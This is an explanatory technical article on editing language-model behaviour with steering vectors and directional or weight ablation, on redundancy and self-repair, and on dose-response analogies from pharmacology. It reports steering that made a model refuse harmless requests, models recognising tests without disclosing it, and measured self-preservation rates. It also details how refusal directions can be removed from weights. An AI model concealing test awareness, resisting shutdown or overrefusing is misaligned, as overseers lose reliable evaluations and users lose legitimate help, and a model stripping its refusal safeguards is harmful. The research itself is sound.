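# Multi-target interventions for editing safety-relevant behaviour in redundant neural networks

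## Activation edits, redundant pathways and the comparison with drugs

A multi-target intervention edits several parts of a neural network at once to change one behaviour. The parts can be components, whole layers, or directions in the network's internal activity. Researchers use these edits on large language models, the networks behind chatbots, when a change at one place has proved too weak. A single-site edit, which changes only one layer, attention head or direction, can fail because it misses the part that matters. It can also fail when it changes the right part, because other parts of the network carry the same behaviour or because later parts offset the change.

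Pharmacologists have dealt with the same problem for much longer. A drug that blocks one protein may do little for a disease if the cell has another route to the same result, and they have spent decades finding out when a second drug helps.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Most current models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information through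 it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for different layers to use different directions without interfering with one another.

Each layer contains two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions in the text and copies a weighted mixture of their contents to the current one. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its own output to the stream. The MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network) then works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe its first matrix as a set of pattern detectors and its second as the vectors that those detectors add to the stream when they fire. *A Geometric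 Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole update for layer ℓ in one line:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is nearly a sum too, with one contribution from each component.

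The "nearly" comes from normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block and before the final scores. In a common version, RMSNorm, the model divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies a learned scale. Because the divisor depends on everything in the stream, an edit that removes one component also changes the scale of all the others. For example, if a stream has two entries, 3 and 4, their root mean square is about 3.54, so the 3 becomes 0.85. Setting the 4 to zero lowers the root mean square to 2.12, and the 3 becomes 1.41.

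### Adding a steering vector

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector to the stream while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the stream at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and α sets the strength. The model's weights don't change, and the remaining layers process the shifted stream as usual. The dose is α times the length of v, so α alone doesn't determine it. *Steering Awareness* (2025), for instance, kept each vector at the raw length computed from the data, so the same α gave a larger dose with some vectors than with others.

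*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to image generators, in which researchers around 2016 found a direction that made faces smile, and to word vectors, whose sums and differences capture some analogies. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model, but they had to run an optimisation for each new vector. Turner and colleagues avoided this by running a model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracting one set of activations from the other, and adding the difference to the model's activations in later runs. When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with roughly 2% without it.

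Later methods average over many examples. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted the mean activation on harmless requests from the mean on harmful ones. When they added the result to one layer of Gemma 7B, the model declined to list the benefits of yoga and warned that yoga could be dangerous.

A steering vector that works well on average can still fail on a given prompt. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a vector's effect depends on the state it is added to and on the computation that follows. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews evidence that on some prompts steering does nothing or pushes the behaviour the wrong way, and argues that this happens when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

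### Removing a direction or a component

Directional ablation takes out whatever lies along a direction. For a vector v of length 1,

h' = h − (v·h)v

The dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v, and directional ablation subtracts exactly that much. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Subtracting a steering vector instead takes away the same amount on every input, which is too little on some and too much on others. But *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that directional ablation cannot set a behaviour to a chosen level, and that nothing guarantees that the edited vector is meaningful. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, the output became nonsense.

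Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every layer and every token position. This is sensible, since a later component could otherwise write the same direction back into the stream, but it makes the edit something of a hybrid because it targets one direction in many places.

Ablating a component means replacing the output of, say, one attention head, and the experimenter has to choose the replacement. A transformer has no null value for a component, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) puts it. Three choices are common:

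- Zero ablation writes zeros.
- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over some set of inputs.
- Resample ablation writes the output that the component gives on a different input.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) observes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral replacement value for an activation. An ablation can hurt performance because it removes information, or because the replacement value gives later layers misleading input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) tries to isolate the effect of losing information by using the replacement value that hurts performance least.

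How much the choice of replacement matters depends on the experiment. When *Through the Looking Glass* replaced the components that its method had identified as necessary for a prediction, all three choices gave results within seven percentage points of each other. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampling. Zeros did better because they also removed components that had been working against the prediction.

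All these edits last only as long as the code that applies them is running. Switch it off and the original model is back. A weight edit changes the stored parameters and so persists. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, is the familiar kind, but directional ablation has a weight version as well. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream,

W' = W − v(vᵀW)

After this change, no component can write along v. Arditi and colleagues show that this is mathematically the same as ablating the direction at run time, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses the two methods interchangeably. However, an operator can remove a run-time edit between conversations, whereas a weight edit is present in every copy of the edited model.

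### Two pathways and a chain

Redundancy is the presence of several components or pathways, any of which can sustain the same behaviour. Its effect on an experiment is easiest to see in a network small enough to work out by hand. Let two components, A and B, each output 1 when some trigger is present, and let a third component, C, receive their sum x and produce the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) builds networks of this sort from a one-layer transformer with two heads. Write ReLU for the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. If C computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), then either A or B is enough. If C computes ReLU(x − 1), it needs both. C could also just pass on the sum. The outputs under zero ablation are:

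| Wiring | Intact | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, ablating A or B alone has no effect, so an experimenter who ablates one component at a time may well conclude that neither contributes to the behaviour. Only ablating both together shows that they do. Where the behaviour needs both components, ablating either one is enough to remove it, and ablating the other has no further effect.

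*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) connects these gates to structures in real transformers. Parallel components that can substitute for each other behave like the top row. Components in a chain, where a later one depends on an earlier one, behave like the middle row. In the paper's hypothetical example of a chain, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer uses the pair to predict "Prize", so breaking either step removes the prediction.

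Redundancy makes a behaviour hard to remove but easy to trigger, and a chain has the opposite effect. Suppose A and B are both off and an edit switches on only A. The behaviour appears if either one is enough to produce it, but if both are needed, as in a chain, nothing happens until B is on too.

Real networks are rarely this simple. Most components raise or lower a logit by some amount, as in the bottom row, and that amount can change after an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that later layers partly compensated when an earlier one was ablated, a phenomenon called self-repair. A partial result from one ablation is therefore compatible with several different wirings.

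### Behaviours for which a partial change is a problem

Research on safety edits often focuses on a few behaviours. Refusal is declining a request, ideally only a harmful one. Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. Toxicity covers insults, threats and similar language. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that a conversation is a test rather than real use.

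In all of these, halving how often a behaviour occurs can bring much less than half the benefit of eliminating it. Suppose a model insults the user in 10% of hostile conversations and an edit cuts that to 5%. Over 50 such conversations, if they are independent, the chance of at least one insult falls only from 99.5% to about 92%. The same arithmetic applies to refusal, because a person whose harmful request fails can reword it and try again. Measured reductions are often smaller than half. When Turner and colleagues steered against toxicity, the average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama-3, and OPT's text became noticeably less fluent.

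Evaluation awareness raises a different worry because it affects whether tests of the other behaviours are meaningful. A model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that UK government testers found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's audits of its later Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers with access to the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts.

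An obvious response is to steer the model away from evaluation awareness and test again. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which such steering changed safety-relevant behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B against awareness barely changed the measured rate of self-preservation, while steering it towards awareness lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. In Qwen3-30B-Thinking, both directions lowered the rate, from 33.2% to 22.4% and 27.0%, though that model's results varied a lot between runs.

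Suppression did not raise the rate in either model, which counts against the suspicion that the models had been hiding self-preservation because they noticed the test. This evidence would be weaker, however, if awareness had more than one pathway.

 A flat result after an edit to one direction is also what the top row of the table would give.

### Targets, doses and combinations

The vocabulary of drug treatment applies fairly directly to network edits. The target is the molecule, usually a protein, that a drug acts on, or the component, layer or direction that an edit changes. The dose is the amount of drug or the size of the edit. Compensation is whatever the rest of the cell or network does to offset the loss of the target. Resistance is the recovery of the disease or behaviour despite treatment, and a combination is two or more drugs or edits used against the same problem. But cells adapt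 over days and evolve over months, while a network with fixed weights does neither as it runs. A drug result can therefore suggest what to try on a network but can't establish whether it will work.

Network pharmacology starts from the redundancy of biological networks. In *Network pharmacology*, Nogales, Mamdouh and colleagues (2022) argue that medicine defines most common diseases by their symptoms and then treats the symptoms. For example, doctors do not know the cause of 95% of cases of high blood pressure. They prescribe drugs that widen the blood vessels to lower the pressure, but some patients still have strokes and heart attacks. Nogales and colleagues argue that the cause of a complex disease is usually a small network of interacting proteins, called a "disease module", and that blocking one protein often achieves little because these networks are resilient. They propose giving two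 or more drugs that act on the same module, each at a lower dose than it would need alone.

Nogales and colleagues distinguish this from "combination therapy", which they define more narrowly than most writers, as the use of drugs that act on unrelated targets and do not treat the cause. They also expect drugs within one module to be synergistic, meaning that together they do more than their separate effects predict. The evidence in the review does not yet support this, and they concede that disease modules still need clinical proof. Two proteins in the same module may lie on parallel routes or one after the other on a single route, and the toy networks show that this difference matters a great deal. Nogales and colleagues make an exception for rare diseases with a fault in a single gene, where one well-chosen target can be enough.

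## Measuring how far an edit changes a behaviour

Whether an edit needs a second target depends on how much of the behaviour the first one removed, and on which prompts. An edit can fall short for reasons other than redundancy, such as a vector that points slightly the wrong way or a strength that suits only some prompts. In those cases, it makes more sense to fix the vector or the strength than to look for another pathway.

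### Settling the test before the first edit

Before making any edit, an experimenter should define the behaviour, choose the test prompts, decide how to score the answers, and run the unedited model on those prompts to get a baseline. Otherwise it is easy to keep trying doses and scoring rules until one combination looks good.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) used a procedure of this kind for 36 writing styles, such as a formal tone or rhyme. For each style they tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 and had another language model score each answer's style and coherence from 0 to 100. They kept the strength with the highest average style score among those that averaged at least 75 for coherence, then searched around it in steps of 0.1. Some vectors still produced little of the style or made the text incoherent. Others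 worked on the tuning questions but much less well when the models wrote emails or summaries. The test prompts should therefore resemble those the edited model will receive in use, and they should not overlap with the prompts used to make the vector.

The scorer used to measure the behaviour should itself be tested. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and compared the results with an independent judge's on 160 completions. Of the replies the scorer labelled as refusals, 97.9% were refusals, but it found only 57.5% of all refusals because it missed replies that declined in other words. At the highest dose, it agreed with the judge only half the time. An error that grows with the dose is worse than a constant one because it distorts how the measured effect changes with dose.

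Coherence needs a separate score because a model that writes gibberish will also score low on behaviours such as insults and flattery. The usual automatic checks look for very short outputs and repeated words, and they can miss badly degraded text. In one experiment in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026), such a check flagged none of 96 steered completions, although lexical diversity, the share of different words in a text, had fallen to 46% of its baseline. Only 12 of the 96 passed a stricter test for recycled phrases and narrow vocabulary, compared with 89 before steering.

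Discarding incoherent answers can change the measured effect of an edit. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), the share of usable answers at the strongest dose fell to 72% in one experiment and 77% in another, so the results at that dose describe only those answers. Suppose an edited model answers 100 prompts, 40 answers are gibberish, and 30 of the other 60 are refusals. The refusal rate is 50% among the usable answers and 30% overall. It is best to report both rates and the number of unusable answers.

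A random direction of the same size makes a useful control. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), ablating a fitted direction at all 80 layers of a model cut the target behaviour from 21 to 9 of 50 completions in one run and from 23 to 5 in another. Ablating a random direction changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 completions in each run but left the behaviour in place. At high doses, however, random directions also do damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that large random vectors reduced lexical diversity by about a third.

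### Producing a behaviour and depending on a direction

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) explains that ablating the direction gives evidence about whether the behaviour needs it. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that ablation shows necessity only under the tested conditions, because another feature might compensate on different inputs, and that addition may bypass the computation that would normally create the feature.

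Success with addition does not imply success with ablation, or vice versa. In the toy networks, addition works and ablation fails when components are redundant, while ablation works and addition fails when they form a chain.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found both patterns in real models. They studied abstention, in which a model says that it doesn't know something. Each pair of prompts asked the same kind of question about one entity the model knew and one it didn't, and the difference in how often the model abstained was the natural gap. They then took a direction that distinguished known from unknown entities and swapped its value between the two prompts:

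- Installation copies the value from the unknown-entity prompt into the known-entity prompt. The score is the rise in abstention divided by the natural gap.
- Removal copies the value the other way. The score is the fall in abstention divided by the natural gap.

A score of 1 means that the swap accounts for the whole gap.

| Model | Natural gap | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.75 points | 0.89 | 0.07 |
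| Gemma 2 2B | 27.70 points | 0.27 | 0.61 |

In Llama, adding the direction could produce about 40 of the 45 points, but removing it took away only about 3. Gemma showed the opposite pattern. Someone who tested only addition in Llama would have thought that the direction controlled abstention, and someone who tested only removal would have discarded it.

Redundancy could explain the Llama result. So could self-repair, which Che and Li mention as a possibility but did not test. In their third test, called downstream rescue, they first made an edit that reduced abstention, then restored the direction's value at a later layer. If pathways are redundant, restoring one should bring the behaviour back. In Llama, this recovered 0.26 of the lost abstention, which is more than the removal score but still not much.

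Removal can also have a weak effect because the edit covers too little of the model. Che and Li fitted a refusal direction and edited the activation's component along it at one layer and one token. Setting that component to its average value on refused prompts raised refusal by 29 percentage points, while setting it to zero lowered refusal by only 5. When they ablated the same direction at every layer and token, refusal fell by 45 points.

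### Effects at more than one dose

A result at one dose can come from several different curves. Pharmacologists describe a drug by its efficacy, the largest effect it can have, and its potency, which they often measure by the dose that gives half of that effect (the EC50). A common curve is

E(d) = Emax / (1 + (EC50/d)ⁿ)

where d is the dose, Emax is the largest effect and n sets the steepness. Suppose that two steering vectors both reduce a behaviour by 40% at dose 10, with n = 2. The first has an Emax of 100% and an EC50 of 12.2, and the second has an Emax of 50% and an EC50 of 5. At dose 30 the first reaches a reduction of 86% and the second only 49%. The first vector needed a higher dose, whereas the second will never get past half.

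In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) fitted S-shaped curves of effect against dose to test whether doses chosen for ordinary chat still work when a model acts as a tool-using agent. Earlier work had summarised the difference as a ratio of the two effects at one dose. In all five cases that Pinto could score, steering looked stronger in the agent setting at one dose and weaker at another. The main change was in potency, measured by the dose needed to reach half the maximum effect. Gemma-3-12B needed 62% of its chat dose as an agent, while Llama-3.1-8B needed about a fifth more than its chat dose.

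These curves have some theoretical support. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved for a simplified model that the probability of the target concept rises with dose along an S-shaped curve, and their tests on eleven language models mostly agreed. They also proved that the model's average prediction error grows with the square of the dose at small doses. They suggest finding the highest dose before the output degenerates, then choosing the dose below it that has the most effect for an acceptable loss of quality.

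The curves are not always this regular. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five traits. Two had a "therapeutic window", a range of doses that worked before the output collapsed. One trait got worse at medium doses and then settled into a different behaviour at high ones. For the other two, higher doses suppressed the model's usual behaviour without replacing it.

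The largest set of such measurements here comes from Khan and colleagues, who steered with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature and can serve as a steering vector. Researchers usually label a feature by the texts that activate it most.

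Khan and colleagues chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text. They added each one at eight strengths, from 0.25 to 20, while the model answered 100 prompts, and defined a feature's steerability as the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. At layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters), 88 of 100 features reached this threshold, nearly all at strengths of 2, 3 or 5. At layer 36 of the 9-billion-parameter version, 54 of 100 did, though the rest may have needed a higher strength. The same nominal strength can also produce changes of very different sizes at different layers. In the smaller model, the change was about 2.5 times as large at layer 24 as at layer 22, and steering at layer 24 made the text incoherent.

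Features with many close neighbours in the dictionary tended to need lower doses. The rank correlation was strongest, at −0.546, in layer 20 of the larger Gemma, and no stronger than −0.266 in Llama. This correlation helps to decide which features to try first, but it does not predict the dose. Khan and colleagues suggest that adding one feature also pushes each neighbour by roughly the dose times the cosine similarity between the two. The neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction. Part of a feature's apparent effect may therefore come from its neighbours. The experiments only increased refusal, so they did not test whether the same features would be good targets for removing it.

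Measuring only how often a target behaviour appears can make an edit look successful when it has also changed the text in other ways, so the text needs to be checked too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Gemma-2-2B with a feature they had labelled as the model's disclaimers about being an AI. At one dose, disclaimers fell from 97.2% of answers to 61.1%, but every answer was now written as a collective "we", and the text was about as varied as before. In Qwen3-1.7B, a high dose of a different feature cut philosophical vocabulary to 1.4% of answers, but 88.9% of all answers at that dose were word loops or nonsense.

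### Partial change without redundancy

An inaccurate estimate of the target direction is perhaps the simplest cause. Suppose a behaviour depends on one direction, b, and the experimenter's estimate of it, v, has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with b. Ablating v then removes 64% of the component along b. If that component had length 1, the edit also adds a component of length 0.48 at right angles to b, which may belong to some other feature. A vector is entangled when it contains part of the target and part of something else in this way. For example, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which spurious biases accounted for much of steering's effect on individual prompts. Discussing the same work, Braun gives the example of a model's preference for answering "A" over "B".

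An estimated direction can separate two sets of examples very well and still be a bad target for ablation. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), the direction that best distinguished the examples was the least effective one to ablate. A classifier can use any difference between the examples, including differences that the rest of the model does not use.

There may also be no single right direction. Braun tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, Braun computed a steering vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 other prompts. The score was the logit of the answer that matched the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, so it could change even when the model's choice did not. The vectors worked on average, but steering moved the score the wrong way on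 about a third of the prompts. This share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

Two measurements of the training activations predicted which datasets would go badly. The first is directional agreement. Each pair of answers gives one difference between activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences, so agreement is the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the vector. The second is separability, or how far apart the two kinds of answer lie along the vector:

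d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

If the two groups have means of 1 and −1, d′ is 4 when each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 when each has a standard deviation of 2. The groups hardly overlap in the first case and overlap a lot in the second. Across the 36 datasets, higher values of either measure were associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

Braun concludes that steering fails mainly because the differences point in inconsistent directions. Their lengths clustered around the average in every dataset, so variation in length was not the main problem. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which shortens the steering vector. In the least steerable datasets, the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as the steering vector, compared with about twice as long in the most steerable ones. A shorter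 vector changes the activations less at the same α, which may explain some of the weaker average effects but not the reversals.

Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, including some with explicit instructions and worked examples, but none was clearly better. The resulting vectors had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, and all of them still shifted behaviour the wrong way on 29% to 43% of test prompts. This suggests that the difficulty lies in how the model represents the behaviour, though the evidence is correlational and comes from one model answering multiple-choice questions. For refusal, other researchers have found several usable directions, so one vector may cover only part of the behaviour.

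Another possible cause is a dose that suits some prompts and not others. In the model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed, raising the dose makes most words more likely up to a peak and then less likely, and the dose at which they peak depends on the prompt. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem between features, where the same strength turned the output to gibberish with some and was too weak with others. Braun's results give little sign that the right dose varies between prompts, but the questions within each dataset had much the same format. Pinto's shifts between chat and agent use are a better guide to what happens when the context changes.

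Finally, an edit can push activations outside their normal range. Che and Li tested a published feature that was more active for unknown entities. The usual large steering vector raised abstention from 33% to 79%. When they set the feature at one token to a high but natural value, abstention rose by only 1.5 points, within the margin of error. A value beyond anything seen on ordinary inputs raised it by 12 points. They suggest that very large edits can work through computations that the feature does not normally affect. Such an edit may still be useful, but it is poor evidence of where the behaviour comes from.

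At extreme doses, αv is much larger than the original h, so after normalisation rescales the stream, little more than the direction of v remains. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the logits then approach the same values for every prompt.

### What an average change of 40% can mean

Suppose a model flatters the user on all 100 test prompts before an edit and on 60 of them after it. The edit may have reduced the chance of flattery to 60% on every prompt, or it may have worked completely on 40 prompts and not at all on the other 60. We can't distinguish these two cases with only one answer per prompt.

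Sampling ten answers per prompt would distinguish the two cases. In the first, about 90% of prompts would get between four and eight flattering answers. In the second, every prompt would get either none or ten. The answers have to be sampled randomly, because a model that always picks the most likely token will give the same answer every time.

If the edit has partly changed the response to every prompt, a higher dose is worth trying as long as the text stays coherent, and after that a second target. If the edit works on 40 prompts and has no effect on the other 60, a higher dose may only damage the responses to the 40. It is better to compare the two groups, which may differ in topic or format. The model may also represent flattery differently in them, in which case each group needs its own vector.

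However, outputs that look all-or-nothing can hide a uniform change in the logits. Suppose the flattering answer's logit is 1 higher than the alternative's on 40 prompts and 3 higher on the other 60, and the edit lowers this gap by 2 on every prompt. A model that always picks the likelier answer will change its answer on only the first 40, even though the edit had the same effect on all 100. A higher dose is then the right response after all. Logit differences such as Braun's would reveal the uniform change.

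Doctors make a similar distinction between partial responders and non-responders. A patient whose blood pressure has fallen somewhat may benefit from a larger dose or an added drug, while a patient with no change may need a different drug. The effect of an edit to a network is easier to measure than the effect of a drug, because an experimenter can run the same prompt from the same starting point with and without the edit, whereas a doctor can't see how a treated patient would have done without treatment.

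### Telling poor aim from compensation

If an edit still changes the behaviour too little at a sensible dose, with the text still coherent, it may have missed its target, or something else in the network may have compensated. Editing several suspected targets together can help distinguish these cases, but a larger edit also does more general damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen3-1.7B that the model could lose one at a time. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 completions turned into sentence frames filled with placeholder codes. To check whether the size of the edit alone could explain this, they also suppressed five other sets of three features, matched for size. None of these produced placeholder codes in 360 completions, though they caused other kinds of damage.

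These observations help to separate the two explanations:

- If installation and removal both have little effect, poor aim is more likely. Strong installation with weak removal points towards redundancy or compensation.
- If a better-fitted direction at the same place and dose removes much more of the behaviour, the first one was badly aimed.
- If the edit fails mostly on prompts whose own activation differences point away from the vector, the vector does not fit those prompts.
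- If the ablated direction reappears at later layers, later components have written it back. If it stays absent and the behaviour continues, either the direction was wrong or another pathway carries the behaviour.
- If later components start to push harder for the behaviour only after the ablation, they are compensating.
- If a second edit does little alone but removes most of what the first one left, and a matched random edit does not, the two targets probably back each other up.

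## How a network compensates for a removed component

Removing a component that contributes a lot to a prediction can change that prediction very little. Researchers measure compensation as the difference between the component's contribution and the effect of removing it.

### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with normalisation held at its usual value. Its total effect is the change in that logit when an experimenter ablates the component and lets all the later layers respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as

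self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits. Ablating it changes the direct effect by −0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3 logits, so the rest of the network has made up 60% of the loss.

This measure covers only a component's direct contribution to the output. Some heads mostly supply information to later layers, so they have little direct effect. Rushing and Nanda leave open whether networks compensate for losing this indirect contribution in the same way.

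For most prompts and layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation also removes an input that later layers may need. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and applied resample ablation to each attention layer and each MLP layer in turn. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than usual, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. It was strongest in the middle layers, where changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

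Wang and colleagues had already seen similar compensation in GPT-2 Small, and they suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, caused it. But Chinchilla 7B also compensates and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

Rushing and Nanda applied resample ablation to one head at a time on ordinary text, using a million tokens from The Pile, a large training dataset, for most models. A head usually matters for only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied enormously between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the direct effect was almost no help in predicting how much removal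 would worsen the model's predictions. They found evidence for several mechanisms and concluded that self-repair probably has no single one.

### Backup heads

The best-studied example comes from a name-completion task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 Small, attention heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. Other heads, called backup name movers, contribute little until an experimenter ablates the name movers, and then they raise the logit in the same way.

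Rushing and Nanda observed these backups moving names on more general text, with nothing ablated. The backups also started to move names in the completion task when they received the version of the residual stream that the name movers normally read. So they were already able to move names, and something in the intact model usually stops them.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that the stream holds a draft of the prediction and that each layer reduces the remaining error, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. A head that has copied the name also leaves a signal in the stream that stops later heads from copying it. Without that signal, a later head copies the name instead. One head in GPT-2 Medium fits this idea well, because the more of its own output they added to its input, the further its direct effect fell. But heads that attend to the previous token, or that continue repeated patterns,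 did not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis may apply to only some of what a model does.

### Layers that erase earlier output

Self-repair can also occur without any component taking over. Suppose that component P adds 1 to a logit and a later component N reads P's output and subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. If ablating P also stops N from subtracting, the logit falls by only 0.3, although P's direct effect was 1. By the definition above, self-repair is 0.7 logits, all of it from the loss of N's subtraction.

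McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tended to lower the score of the most likely token, and lowered it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this compensation to a few neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, they ablated one head and looked at the neuron in the final layer that compensated most. In more than 40% of cases, this neuron alone made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. But the neurons differed from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons for more than 16% of the tokens examined. Someone who identified the main compensating neurons on one prompt would therefore probably miss those that compensate on another.

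Components often oppose each other even in unedited models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared layer outputs over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers wrote partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent early in training and appeared by about a fifth of the way through. When the researchers scaled one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

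GPT-2 has backup heads and self-repair but showed no such pattern between adjacent layers, so correction by the next layer can't explain all compensation.

### Rescaling by normalisation

Even the last step before the logits can produce self-repair. Write r for the final residual stream, L for the direction that scores the correct token, and S for the factor by which normalisation divides the stream. Then

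logit = (r·L) / S

Suppose an ablation changes a head's output by ΔH and affects no other component. The new stream is r + ΔH and the new divisor is S′. The change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, is (ΔH·L)/S because it uses the old divisor. Substituting gives

new logit = (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the old logit and ΔDE leaves the self-repair:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1)(logit + ΔDE)

If the stream gets shorter, the divisor S′ is smaller than S, and what remains is amplified. For example, if a token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ = 1.02, the self-repair is 0.02 × (10 − 0.5) = 0.19 logits. A ratio of about 1.03 would account for all of the 0.3 logits in the earlier example, even if no later component changed its output.

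Removing a head's output H shortens the stream when 2(r·H) is greater than the squared length of H, so H must point broadly the same way as the stream. This is likely when a head has a large direct effect, because other components are usually pushing towards the same token. Rushing and Nanda checked one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens with zero ablation, on 99% with mean ablation and on 91% with resample ablation.

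One estimate is that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect, but this is meant as a rough indication. The estimate uses only the top 2% of tokens and caps each token's percentage between 0 and 100, because a few extreme ratios would otherwise have dominated the average. With the cap, the figure could also mean that normalisation more than made up the loss in 30% of cases and did little in the others.

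The final rescaling multiplies all the logits by nearly the same factor, so it makes the model more confident without changing which token ranks first. If the model always picks the most likely token, this form of repair can't bring back a removed answer, although the repair will still show up in logit measurements.

### How much each mechanism contributes

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, worked out a way to divide self-repair between these mechanisms. They used the name-completion task and measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. After ablating the heads that retrieve the correct name, they calculated

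loss at the output = contribution removed − release − backup − normalisation

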